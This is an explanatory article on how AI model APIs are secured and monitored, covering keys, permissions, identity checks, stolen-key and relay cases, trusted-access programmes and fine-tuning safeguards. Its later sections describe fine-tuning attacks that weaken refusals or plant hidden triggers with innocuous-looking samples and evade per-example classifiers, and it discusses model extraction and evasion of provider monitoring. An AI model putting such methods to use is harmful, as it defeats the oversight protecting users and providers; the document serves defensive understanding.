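# Access controls and monitoring for AI model APIs

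## What a model API is and what can go wrong with it

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules for how one program makes requests of another. AI companies sell access to their models through APIs. A customer's program sends a request over the internet to a model running on the company's computers, which send back the model's output. The model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, stay on the company's computers, so the company can control who uses the model and how much, and can monitor that use. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download can do neither.

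A model API usually has many functions, each with its own address, called an endpoint. One endpoint generates text. Others store files, transcribe speech or fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. OpenAI's reference guide, *API Overview*, also describes administration endpoints, which customers use to manage their users, projects and keys. These endpoints require a special kind of key.

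The provider is the company that hosts the model and runs the API. Its customer is often a deployer, an organisation that builds the API into its own product or internal tools. The end user is the person whose request reaches the model.

### The path of one request

A hypothetical housing charity runs a web chat for tenants. A tenant types that her landlord wants her out by Friday and asks whether that is legal. The charity's server adds its own instructions before her question, attaches a credential and sends everything to the provider's text-generation endpoint.

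The provider first authenticates each request to establish which account it comes from. Customers usually authenticate with an API key, a long secret string sent with every request, though OpenAI also accepts access tokens that expire after a short time. Anthropic's guide *Claude API errors* says that a malformed, expired or revoked key returns error 401. OpenAI returns the same code when the key is correct but the request comes from a network address outside the customer's approved list. If the customer has no such list, holding the key is normally enough. Authentication therefore shows the provider that someone has the charity's key, but gives it no information about the tenant.

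The next step is authorisation, which determines what the caller may do. The charity's key might allow text generation but not fine-tuning. Anthropic returns a 403 error when a key lacks permission for a request. OpenAI lists a key without permission for the endpoint among the causes of a 401 error, and uses 403 for callers in countries it does not serve. A deployer therefore cannot always tell from the error code whether a request failed authentication or authorisation.

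Then the provider checks the quota. It counts requests and tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate, and returns error 429 once the account exceeds its limit. OpenAI applies its rate limits to the whole organisation, not to each user, so one runaway script at the charity could block every tenant's requests. The same error code also covers spending limits, such as a project's monthly limit.

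Input screening is the first step that depends on the content of the tenant's question. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, checks whether the prompt falls into a category the provider forbids. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when the classifiers decline a request, the API returns an ordinary response that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and notes the policy area. A deployer whose software checks only for error codes will miss the refusal.

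The model then computes the answer, a step called inference. The tenant's question takes a single exchange. A model working as an agent takes more, because it calls tools such as a search engine or a database and acts on what they return. Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud, therefore supports screening at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's reply and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview.

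Output screening has a timing problem because many chat products stream the answer, showing the words as the model produces them. Anthropic's classifiers can end a stream partway through, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes, but the reader may already have seen the opening sentences. If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may hold the stream back until further checks have passed, and if they fail, the user sees nothing. Users it wrongly suspects get their answers late.

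The provider also keeps a record. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' output. Every response includes a request ID, which the charity and the provider can use to find the same event in their separate records.

Later analysis can reveal patterns across multiple requests. Microsoft runs algorithms that search for recurring content or behaviour suggesting abuse. It may then sample the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by AI models and, where necessary, by its own staff. If the findings lead a provider to suspend an account, that account's next request is rejected before it reaches the model.

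### Who can see what

No party sees the whole of this.

| Party | Sees | Sees little or nothing of |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The account, the timing and volume of its requests, and the text of prompts and answers during processing (afterwards only if it keeps them) | Who the end user is, and what becomes of the answer |
| Deployer | Its own users' accounts, their prompts and the answers, and the instructions it adds | Other customers' traffic, and most of the provider's analysis |
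| End user | Her own messages and the answers on her screen | The deployer's instructions, and often which company runs the model and how long anyone keeps the conversation |
| Cloud reseller | Identity and billing records, plus prompts and answers if it runs the model itself | The content, where the model's developer runs the model |

Thousands of tenants reach the provider under one key, so the provider doesn't know which of them sent a given request. The charity can help by sending a stable code for each person, which it makes by hashing (scrambling irreversibly) an email address or user number. OpenAI calls this a safety identifier and recommends it without requiring it. With the identifier, OpenAI can block one abusive person. Without it, the company may have to act against the whole organisation. Somebody who opens a second account gets a new code, so the code's reliability depends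 on the charity's sign-up process. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to make users register and log in, but also accepts a session ID for visitors who have not, which identifies a visit more than a person.

Cloud resellers sell access to models that other companies developed. What the reseller and the developer can each see depends on which of them runs the machines. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude under both arrangements. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service in which Anthropic runs the models, sets the rate limits and processes the prompts, while AWS checks credentials and handles billing. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS does all of this, which makes it the provider in the sense used here.

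Anthropic does not receive the content that passes through Amazon Bedrock. For two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores most customers' traffic for up to 30 days to search it for abuse, and may have people review whatever its classifiers flag, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Customers must agree to this review before they can call these models, according to AWS's *Data retention*, and AWS does not share the text with Anthropic. Microsoft similarly promises that OpenAI cannot see the prompts customers send to OpenAI's models on Azure. A developer who suspects somebody of copying its model through several sales channels therefore has no text to examine from some of them, and depends on the reseller to look.

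### Three kinds of harm

*Misuse* is the use of a model for a purpose that its provider forbids because it harms others. For example, a man might have a model write four hundred emails impersonating a bank, each tailored to a different pensioner. This is misuse because the emails are meant for fraud, even though he is using his own paid account and API key.

*Model extraction* is learning a model's parameters, or reproducing its abilities, by querying it. A start-up might send two million questions about algebra and Python programming, any one of which could have come from a student, then save the answers and train a rival model on them without permission. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is ordinary engineering when the provider has agreed to it. OWASP's *Input threats*, a catalogue of attacks and defences from a non-profit that publishes free security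 guidance, uses the term "model exfiltration" for copying a model by harvesting its answers on a large scale.

A *privacy incident* is the exposure of prompts, outputs, files or personal data to someone not entitled to them. Suppose the housing charity numbers its saved chats in sequence, and a tenant changes the last digit of a web address and sees a neighbour's account of his debts. The fault is in the charity's website, where the provider could hardly have noticed it. The tenant meant no harm, and the model and the provider's systems worked properly.

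The three cases have different victims (the pensioners, the model's developer and the neighbour) and are detected from different evidence. Someone reading the bank emails would probably spot the fraud after a few of them. The start-up's copying is visible in the volume and pattern of its questions. The charity's leak can be found only by comparing who opened a conversation with who wrote it.

One event can still cause all three harms. Suppose a volunteer publishes code on the web that contains the charity's API key. Whoever finds the key can generate the bank emails, collect answers for a rival model and, if the key's permissions extend to stored files, download the eviction notices that tenants have uploaded. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and saved conversations until the customer deletes them. It can do so even for a customer with zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to keep prompts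 and responses after processing, because the commitment does not cover every endpoint. The thief's requests all pass authentication because the key is real, and the charity is billed for them. OpenAI says that revoking a key takes effect within a few seconds, but someone must first discover the leak.

### Deciding beforehand and judging afterwards

Access control determines whether a caller gets an answer, while monitoring uses what the provider or deployer has already observed to judge whether something is wrong. Authentication, authorisation and quota checks are access controls because they happen before the answer is given, and later analysis is monitoring. Screening does some of both, because the same classifier result can stop a request and then remain in the log as evidence about the account. *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist from the American research institute RAND, has separate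 entries for the two. Under one, operators should give each application its own token and only the privileges it needs, and under another, they should monitor for unauthorised access and misuse.

Access control alone is not enough, because the provider grants permission before it knows what the caller will do. At that point it has only an account name, a payment card and perhaps a stated purpose. A worried parent and a would-be poisoner can ask in identical words which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. Extraction is even harder to prevent this way, because a start-up copying the model may have permission for every question it sends, and the harm comes from the accumulated answers. Permissions tight enough to make copying impractical would also shut out honest customers who send a lot of traffic.

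Monitoring often comes too late. Nobody can recall a fraudulent email once it has been sent, or an answer once it is in a rival's training data. Under OpenAI's procedure for high-risk requests to its GPT-5 model, for example, an organisation that repeatedly crosses the risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. A week seems fair for a deployer that has to track down one bad customer, but it is a long time if the deployer itself is the abuser. Monitoring also depends on records, and OWASP lists incomplete logs and legal limits on keeping data among its weaknesses. Blocking accounts at the first sign of trouble would be faster, but OWASP also warns that overly aggressive responses disrupt legitimate use.

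Each control makes the other more useful. OWASP recommends a rate limit for each user, key or session, partly because slowing an attacker down leaves time to detect the attack. The limit doesn't detect the attack itself, but it caps how many requests the attacker can make before somebody checks the log. Suppose the charity's key is limited to 1,000 requests an hour. If a thief finds the key at 9 p.m. on Friday and the charity revokes it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief can make at most 60,000 requests in those 60 hours. That may be enough for a fraud, but it is far fewer than the start-up's two million.

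The delay matters more now that hosted models can carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic lets an agent session run for up to six hours without user input on Claude Platform on AWS, and sets no such limit on its own platform. OWASP notes that a compromised agent may keep acting while investigators assess the alert, so it recommends that operators be able to revoke the agent's credentials and cut off its tools without relying on the agent to cooperate.

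## Identity: keys, accounts and verified users

### Four meanings of "user"

A provider that says it has blocked a user may mean any of four things. It may have cancelled a credential, the secret that a program sends with each request. It may have closed an account, the provider's record of a customer, including its members, keys and payment method. It may have refused to serve a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that can sign a contract and be held to it in court. Or it may have stopped the individual typing the prompts.

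Keys, accounts and users rarely match one to one. A housing charity may be one legal person with one account, perhaps a dozen keys and several thousand tenants. A fraudster may be one human with 300 accounts, none in his own name. An agent may work through the night with nobody at the keyboard.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid API key | The caller holds a secret that belongs to this account | Whether the caller stole it |
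| Email address, phone number and payment card | Someone controlled all three at sign-up | Whether they were that person's own, and how many other accounts the same person has |
| Network address | Where the last visible machine is | Where the person is, if the traffic came through a proxy |
| Login with a physical security key | Whoever logged in had the device | Whether that was its owner, and who uses the account's API keys |
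| Photo ID and live selfie | A face matched a document on one day | Who uses the account afterwards, and for what |
| Business registration | A company of this name exists | Who controls it, and which employees will use the model |

None of these checks identifies who is sending a given request. The photo ID check comes closest, but the provider did it only once, perhaps months ago, and the only credential sent with each request is a key.

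### What a thief gets from each credential

The simplest credential is a long-lived API key, which an employee creates on the provider's website and pastes into the server's settings. Anyone who has a copy can do everything the key permits until somebody revokes it. A thief can therefore keep using the key for as long as nobody notices, though a spending cap may limit the bill.

Each OpenAI key belongs to one project within an organisation, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* warns customers that a key from one project gives no access to another. Giving each application its own project is one way to follow RAND's advice of one token per application. Suppose the charity keeps its tenant chat in one project and a tool for writing fundraising letters in another. Someone who steals the letter tool's key cannot use it to download the tenants' files. The charity can revoke the stolen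 key without taking the chat offline, but the key has no expiry date.

A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. The charity's chat can therefore keep running after the volunteer who set it up leaves and the charity deletes her login. A stolen service account key gives a thief about the same access as any other key with the same permissions. He may keep that access longer, because nobody logs in as the service account and notices something odd, and the account has no leaving date that would prompt someone to delete it.

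The fourth kind is a short-lived token issued to a verified workload, "workload" being the usual word for a running program such as the charity's chat server. The method is known as workload identity federation, and in outline it works like this:

1. The charity registers a rule with the provider, for example "accept the chat server that runs in our cloud account".
2. When the server starts, the cloud platform gives it a digitally signed statement of which program it is.
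3. The server sends this statement to the provider.
4. The provider checks the signature and the rule, then returns an access token that soon expires, often within an hour.
5. The server uses the token for its requests and repeats the exchange when it runs out.

The charity no longer has a permanent secret that someone could paste into public code. A stolen token works only until it expires, but a thief who has taken over the server can request new tokens as the real program does.

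### Rotation and revocation

Revocation helps only after somebody has discovered a leak. Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, so it also disables stolen keys when nobody has noticed the theft. The charity creates a new key, moves its programs over, checks that nothing still uses the old key and then revokes it. If it skips the last step, both keys keep working.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide to a scheme for vetted security professionals, members must replace their API keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment in a seven-day life stays valid for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest of the scheme's three tiers will not allow long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends workload identity federation instead.

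Rotating keys does little if the thief still has access to the system where they are kept. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its Claude models, describes intruders who created new credentials in their victims' accounts to keep their access after a rotation. Another group offered discounted AI access through software that stole credentials. Whenever a victim reset a stolen key or session, the software stole the new one from the same computer. Victims have to remove such software before changing their keys.

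### Stolen keys in use

The longest account of a single stolen key in Anthropic's report concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. In several break-ins, they took the target's AI API keys from its software vendors. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform, continue an attack on a non-profit and work further on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

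One member of the group had automated the search for credentials. Using ten rented servers, this person downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and scanned the code for secrets that developers had left in it. The system tested each secret and forwarded the working ones, sorted into more than 100 types, to a chat group.

In a second, longer case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 against European political parties, media and think tanks, entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist's scanner collected keys from public containers, which developers use to distribute ready-to-run software. It then rotated requests among the keys to mix the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets.

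Anthropic describes a stolen API key as loot, compute and cover. The thief can sell the key, run attacks on computing that the owner pays for, and have those attacks recorded under the owner's account. Cover matters most for monitoring, because a new account that starts scanning networks on its first day looks suspicious, while a software company's account with two years of steady coding traffic can hide much of the same activity. In all the key thefts it describes, Anthropic found that the keys came from customers' systems, not its own.

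Thieves often don't need to break in to get API keys, because developers leak them in public code. GitGuardian, a security company that scans code for exposed credentials, counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). These came from public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, and included 113,000 keys for the Chinese provider DeepSeek. GitHub's Push Protection filter is meant to stop developers from uploading secrets, but it is much more likely to miss keys from newer AI vendors. People in sensitive jobs also leak keys. Krebs on Security reported in July 2025 that Marko Elez, a US government employee with access to sensitive Social Security databases, had leaked an API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

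The count shows how many keys were exposed, but not how many anyone stole or used, and it covers AI services, a wider category than model APIs. Leaked secrets tend to stay usable for a long time. Of the valid secrets of all kinds that leaked in 2022, 64% were still unrevoked in 2026, according to daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks*. GitGuardian's free service sent developers 2.5 million warning emails in 2025, so many owners had presumably heard about their leaks. But before revoking a key, someone has to work out which programs will stop working without it.

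### A code for each end user

Everything so far concerns the provider's customer. To single out one abusive tenant, the provider relies on the code the charity sends for each person, usually a hashed email address or user number.

Hashing an identifier may not hide it, because anyone can hash a guess and check for a match, even though nobody can reverse the calculation. If the charity numbers its tenants from 1 to 50,000 and hashes the bare number, someone with the codes can hash all 50,000 numbers in under a second and match every one. Email addresses take longer, but there are long lists from old data breaches to try. The charity can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the calculation, or by assigning each tenant a random code and keeping the table that links codes to names on its own server.

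Even a random code reduces privacy, because it links a person's requests to one another. The provider can see that whoever asked about eviction in March also asked about debt in May and a violent partner in June, instead of seeing only unconnected questions from the charity's account. If one of those messages contains the person's name, the provider can connect the whole history to them. The code is therefore a pseudonym and does not make the person anonymous. European data-protection law generally still treats such data as personal if somebody can link it back to an individual.

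The charity can reduce this problem by issuing new codes every month, but an abuser's record then restarts every month too. It can also use a different secret for each provider so that providers cannot match their records, which seems worth doing in any case.

All of this assumes that the deployer is honest. The provider cannot check the codes, so a dishonest deployer can send a thousand invented ones or the same one for everybody. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that some third-party aggregators, which sell access to many models through one interface, automatically obscure the data about who is asking.

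### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. To enforce a rule like this, a provider has to judge where a customer is, mostly from their network address, phone number and payment card. A customer can buy any of these from another country. Anthropic found propaganda operations using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from another place.

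Most people who want to get around such rules buy access from a relay, often called a "transfer station" in China, rather than assembling all this themselves. The relay opens accounts in permitted countries and forwards its customers' requests through them. Anthropic says that these services create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and also use stolen API keys. The NSA, CISA and FBI also report a cheaper method, in which companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

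A relay shows why the four meanings of "user" need separate names. The credential is valid and the account exists, and somebody may even be paying for it, but the legal person has an invented or borrowed identity. The human at the keyboard could be anyone, and there may be more than one. One account that Anthropic investigated had a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers in the United States. It served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory.

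Sometimes the person making a request doesn't know which model is answering it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought Kimi was answering them. MiniMax, also a Chinese developer, set up a relay through a shell company with no visible link to itself. Anyone checking the registration number would have found a genuine company, but nothing connecting it to MiniMax.

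Relays also put their customers at risk. Some save conversations and sell them to AI developers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials.

When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, they can require the user to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail to do so. Most honest customers avoid the check, but it works only on relays that Anthropic already suspects. A lawful reseller, such as a coding tool built on Claude, can give its customers a link to register with Anthropic themselves. This restores the connection between account and person that relays are meant to break.

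### Verified access to riskier capabilities

A provider doesn't need to know much about its customers for most uses of a model, but Anthropic and OpenAI now require an application for a few uses. Both companies train or filter their general models to refuse certain requests in computer security and biology, and relax these refusals for customers they have vetted.

OpenAI's computer security programme is called both Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February 2026 with an automated identity check, and that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October.

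| Tier | Who may apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID, possibly a live selfie; registration details for organisations; a description of the security work | Malware analysis, incident response, testing whether reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of professional security testing | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) |
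| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and a hardware key for individuals; a business check for organisations if requested | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | A separate approval with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on more of the general ones |
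| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and research purpose | General models for legitimate biological work |

Anthropic's applicants use its Verification Portal to verify as an individual or a business. An owner or administrator submits one application for the organisation, giving its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted contract, report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer because of demand.

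Individuals applying to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that must be present at login. They then switch off passwords and emailed login codes, which phishers can steal. A company called Persona may run a "Know Your Business" check on organisations before OpenAI makes its own assessment. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model in the programme, on 5 November 2026 as a system for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that it would go to a small number of approved customers at first. Organisations approved for Daybreak Red need separate approval from OpenAI to use this model. By default, API requests to it must also come from network addresses that the customer has listed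 in advance, so someone who steals a key also needs access to the customer's network.

On both companies' APIs, approval takes effect only when an administrator switches it on for a particular project or workspace, which cannot be the default one. Anthropic's developer console enforces some of the conditions. A workspace stays inactive until its keys meet the rules, and an organisation that exceeds its seat limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Other conditions rely on the applicant's word. For the upper two tiers, organisations attest that they run background checks on staff and control outgoing network traffic.

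Applicants for biology access face more questions about their own governance. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against abuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of specialist models, has two tiers, Discovery for everyday laboratory work and Research for frontier biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits both to internal use by approved staff. Laboratories at US universities have a separate route that does not include the API. In August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model still passed virology and toxicology questions to an older model. Anthropic planned to offer vetted researchers trusted access, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

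Both companies forbid members to resell their access. Anthropic lets security firms apply separately to serve clients, usually on condition that the clients never prompt the model themselves, and it may remove members who serve clients without approval. It can also narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's biology terms allow it to suspend or end access without a refund. Under OpenAI's cyber programme terms, a customer must cover third-party claims arising from prohibited use of its approved credentials, without the usual limits on liability, which gives it good reason to protect its keys.

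### The case for stronger identity checks

The argument for tying a capability to a verified identity needs five premises:

1. The text of a request often does not reveal whether its purpose is harmful.
2. Knowing who is asking helps to settle that.
3. The check costs an abuser more than it costs an honest user.
4. The harm it prevents outweighs the harm it does to people who are shut out or who hand over their documents.
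5. The person who passed the check is the one who uses the access.

The claim that a request can hide its purpose is strong in computer security. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw in system code takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. The claim also holds in parts of biology. Anthropic found two researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, in projects framed largely as drug development, and its biological safety classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can both permit the beneficial work in such areas and stop the harmful work, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The claim is much weaker for ordinary misuse, because a request for four hundred emails impersonating a bank, for example, is recognisable as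 fraud whoever makes it.

Knowing who a user is tells a provider less about their purpose than one might expect. An accredited testing firm's identity is useful evidence because such a firm has an obvious reason to want an exploit. But two members of an espionage group in Anthropic's report were undergraduates at a Chinese university, and one was interviewing for a job at a security company. Their identity documents would presumably have been valid. A provider therefore has to judge the institution as well as the document, and that judgment is far more open to dispute. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment an applicant works in, the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

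Whether identity checks burden abusers more than honest users depends on how thorough the checks are. Requiring only an email address and a payment card does little to hinder abusers. Operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and moved to another when Anthropic banned it. Faking thousands of industry accreditations would be much harder. Anthropic also reports that one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, and that the company found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, its restricted model line. These reports fit the theory that stricter checks hinder abusers more, but they don't prove it, because Mythos has stronger content safeguards as well as fewer users, and Anthropic can report only the abuse it detects.

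#### Who gets shut out

O'Shei objects that gating favours companies able to afford high-tier contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no security budget. This leaves independent maintainers facing automated tools that find flaws in their code. The programmes partly address this by letting individuals apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also offers subsidised access to non-profits and open-source maintainers, though it is not guaranteed. But only organisations can join the upper tiers, so a lone maintainer can use the lower tier to check a reported flaw but cannot apply for the model best at finding new ones. Researchers in ineligible countries may have no way to get access, whatever their credentials.

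Mistakes also harm honest users. On OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one person described passing verification, using the programme for a day and then finding the account marked as unverified, with no explanation. Others replied that the same had happened to them. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is. In biology, OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, so those who fail to get into the programme can still face that friction.

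#### The documents themselves

Identity checks create a new store of sensitive data that could leak. Unlike an API key, which a customer can replace in minutes, a leaked passport scan stays useful to a fraudster for years, and a face can't be replaced at all. Attackers can also imitate verification pages to steal identity documents. The group that targeted the unreleased Claude model had earlier built fake verification sites for other services. These sites relayed the real identity check to victims while the attackers captured their documents and verified sessions.

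Verified users often give up privacy in their prompts too. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to accept data retention unless they already have an exemption, which creates a record of a named researcher's work on unfixed flaws. This may be a reasonable condition for access to exploit-writing tools, but it would be unreasonable for a tenant with a question about eviction. That is a good reason not to require document checks for ordinary access.

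#### Bought and borrowed identities

The weakest assumption in identity verification is that the person who passed the check is the one using the access. The same criminal group ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory", in which bots signed up to financial exchanges and marketplaces, passed the automated identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later use. Verified accounts can also be sold, stolen or handed over by a dishonest employee. These accounts are worth more when a programme is stricter, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and members of trusted-access programmes.

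In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form, OpenAI writes that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially in combination with its other safeguards. Hardware keys, seven-day credentials and lists of permitted network addresses make it more likely that the person using the API is the person who was approved, because they tie access to a device, an expiry date or a building. If an approved tester lends a colleague an unlocked laptop, none of these controls will detect the change of user.

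## Permissions, quotas and spending limits

After accepting a key, the provider must decide what the key's holder may do and how much of it. A permission is a rule with five parts: the caller, the model, the endpoint, the feature and any conditions. For example, a hospital's letter-writing program may use a mid-priced model's text-generation endpoint, without web search and only from the hospital's network. A rule that leaves out one of these parts often allows more than its author intended. If the hospital names the model but not the endpoint, the program may be able to fine-tune the model as well as use it.

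### Roles and attributes

Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and then assigns people to it. OpenAI, for example, suggests a "Model Engineer" role that covers text generation, files and fine-tuning. A role can apply to one project or to the whole organisation, and someone with several roles has the permissions of all of them. API keys also have permissions. A request succeeds only if both the key and one of its owner's project roles allow it, so users can't widen their own access by creating a key with broader permissions.

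Roles only add permissions, so an administrator cannot use one to take access away. A contractor whose organisation-wide role lets her read files can read them in every project, even if she also has a narrower role in one of them. OpenAI therefore advises giving contractors no organisation-wide role. Despite its name, OpenAI's preset organisation "reader" role lets its holder upload files and start fine-tuning jobs.

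Some requests are hard to decide by role. Suppose a hospital doctor asks at 3 a.m. to open a saved letter about a patient on Ward 7. The "doctor" role can let her read either every patient's letters or none. The hospital could create a role for each ward and shift, but 40 wards and three shifts would need 120 roles, and somebody would have to move doctors between them every eight hours. OpenAI warns that a role change can take up to 30 minutes to apply.

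Attribute-based access control decides each request from facts about the caller, the object and the circumstances. For example, a single hospital-wide rule can let a doctor open a patient's letter if she is on duty and the patient is on her ward. When she moves to another ward, she loses access to the letter without anyone editing a role.

Such a rule can fail because it depends on the rota. If Dr Adeyemi is covering for a sick colleague and nobody has recorded the swap, the system denies her access to the letter when she needs it. The rule also makes it harder to list in advance everyone who can read a given letter, which matters to an auditor. A sensible compromise is to use roles to decide who may use an endpoint and attributes to decide whose records they may see.

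### What each endpoint exposes

How tightly to restrict an endpoint depends on what someone could do with access to it.

| Function | What access exposes |
|---|---|
| Text generation | The model's abilities, and the customer's budget |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model considered each possible next token, which can help someone copy it |
| Fine-tuning | The model's behaviour, including its refusals |
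| Files | Every document that staff or users have uploaded and not deleted |
| Batch jobs | Text generation in bulk, with the results stored for later collection |
| Tool use | Whatever the tools can reach, such as a patient database or an email account |
| Administration | Everybody else's access, including keys, members and limits |

Batch jobs let customers who can wait for their answers submit many requests in one call. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a batch can hold 100,000 requests, and a customer on the lowest standard tier can have 200,000 waiting in the queue. Someone with a stolen key could therefore request 200,000 answers in two calls. OpenAI doesn't let customers include batch jobs in a custom role, so researchers who need them have to take a preset role that allows them, along with its other permissions.

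Permissions for tool use should name the tools, because the same text-generation endpoint can trigger a harmless dictionary lookup or a program that deletes records. RAND recommends restricting a model's access to network resources, internal services and other APIs.

An administrator also needs to know whether a restriction applies to the API or only to the website. OpenAI enforces the same permissions on both. Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a guide to dividing an account into compartments, describes a "Limited Developer" role. Users with this role cannot download or delete files on the website's file page, but the restriction covers only the website. They can also create API keys, so they may still be able to download or delete files through the API.

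### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs especially tight permissions because it changes the model. Training on a customer's examples can weaken the refusals the developer built in, even if the customer doesn't intend it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a model fine-tuned on ten benign examples complied with harmful requests 80.8% of the time.

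A common safeguard is to run a classifier over the uploaded examples and reject the dataset if it flags too many. This suits the threat described in *Antibody* (2026), where a customer uploads a dataset that mixes ordinary examples, such as maths problems, with openly harmful ones, whether deliberately or by mistake.

The classifier checks examples one at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from the pattern across them. An attacker could upload 1,000 examples that are each harmless, and the classifier would correctly pass them all. Together, they may teach the model to obey a certain persona, use a private code or behave differently after a trigger phrase. Making the classifier stricter doesn't help much, because it would also reject legitimate examples that look the same. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built attacks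 entirely from unsuspicious samples and concluded that any defence that looks for individual harmful samples is fundamentally limited. This applies to checks on later requests to the model as well as checks on the training data.

Attackers can sometimes evade classifiers even when every training example contains something harmful. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed harmful questions and answers inside otherwise ordinary training examples. Classifiers that judged whole examples detected substantially less of the harmful content when it was hidden this way.

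#### Auditing the finished model

The alternative is to examine the whole fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on five benign fine-tuned models and eight harmful ones whose datasets had all passed basic content moderation. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

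The agent typically read some of the data, guessed what the attacker was trying to teach and questioned both models as the attacker would. Imitating the attacker matters because several of the harmful models looked fairly safe when asked ordinary harmful questions. The table gives the share of audits of harmful models that the agent flagged at three false-positive rates.

| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
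|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set of harmful questions only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models, and harmful questions adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
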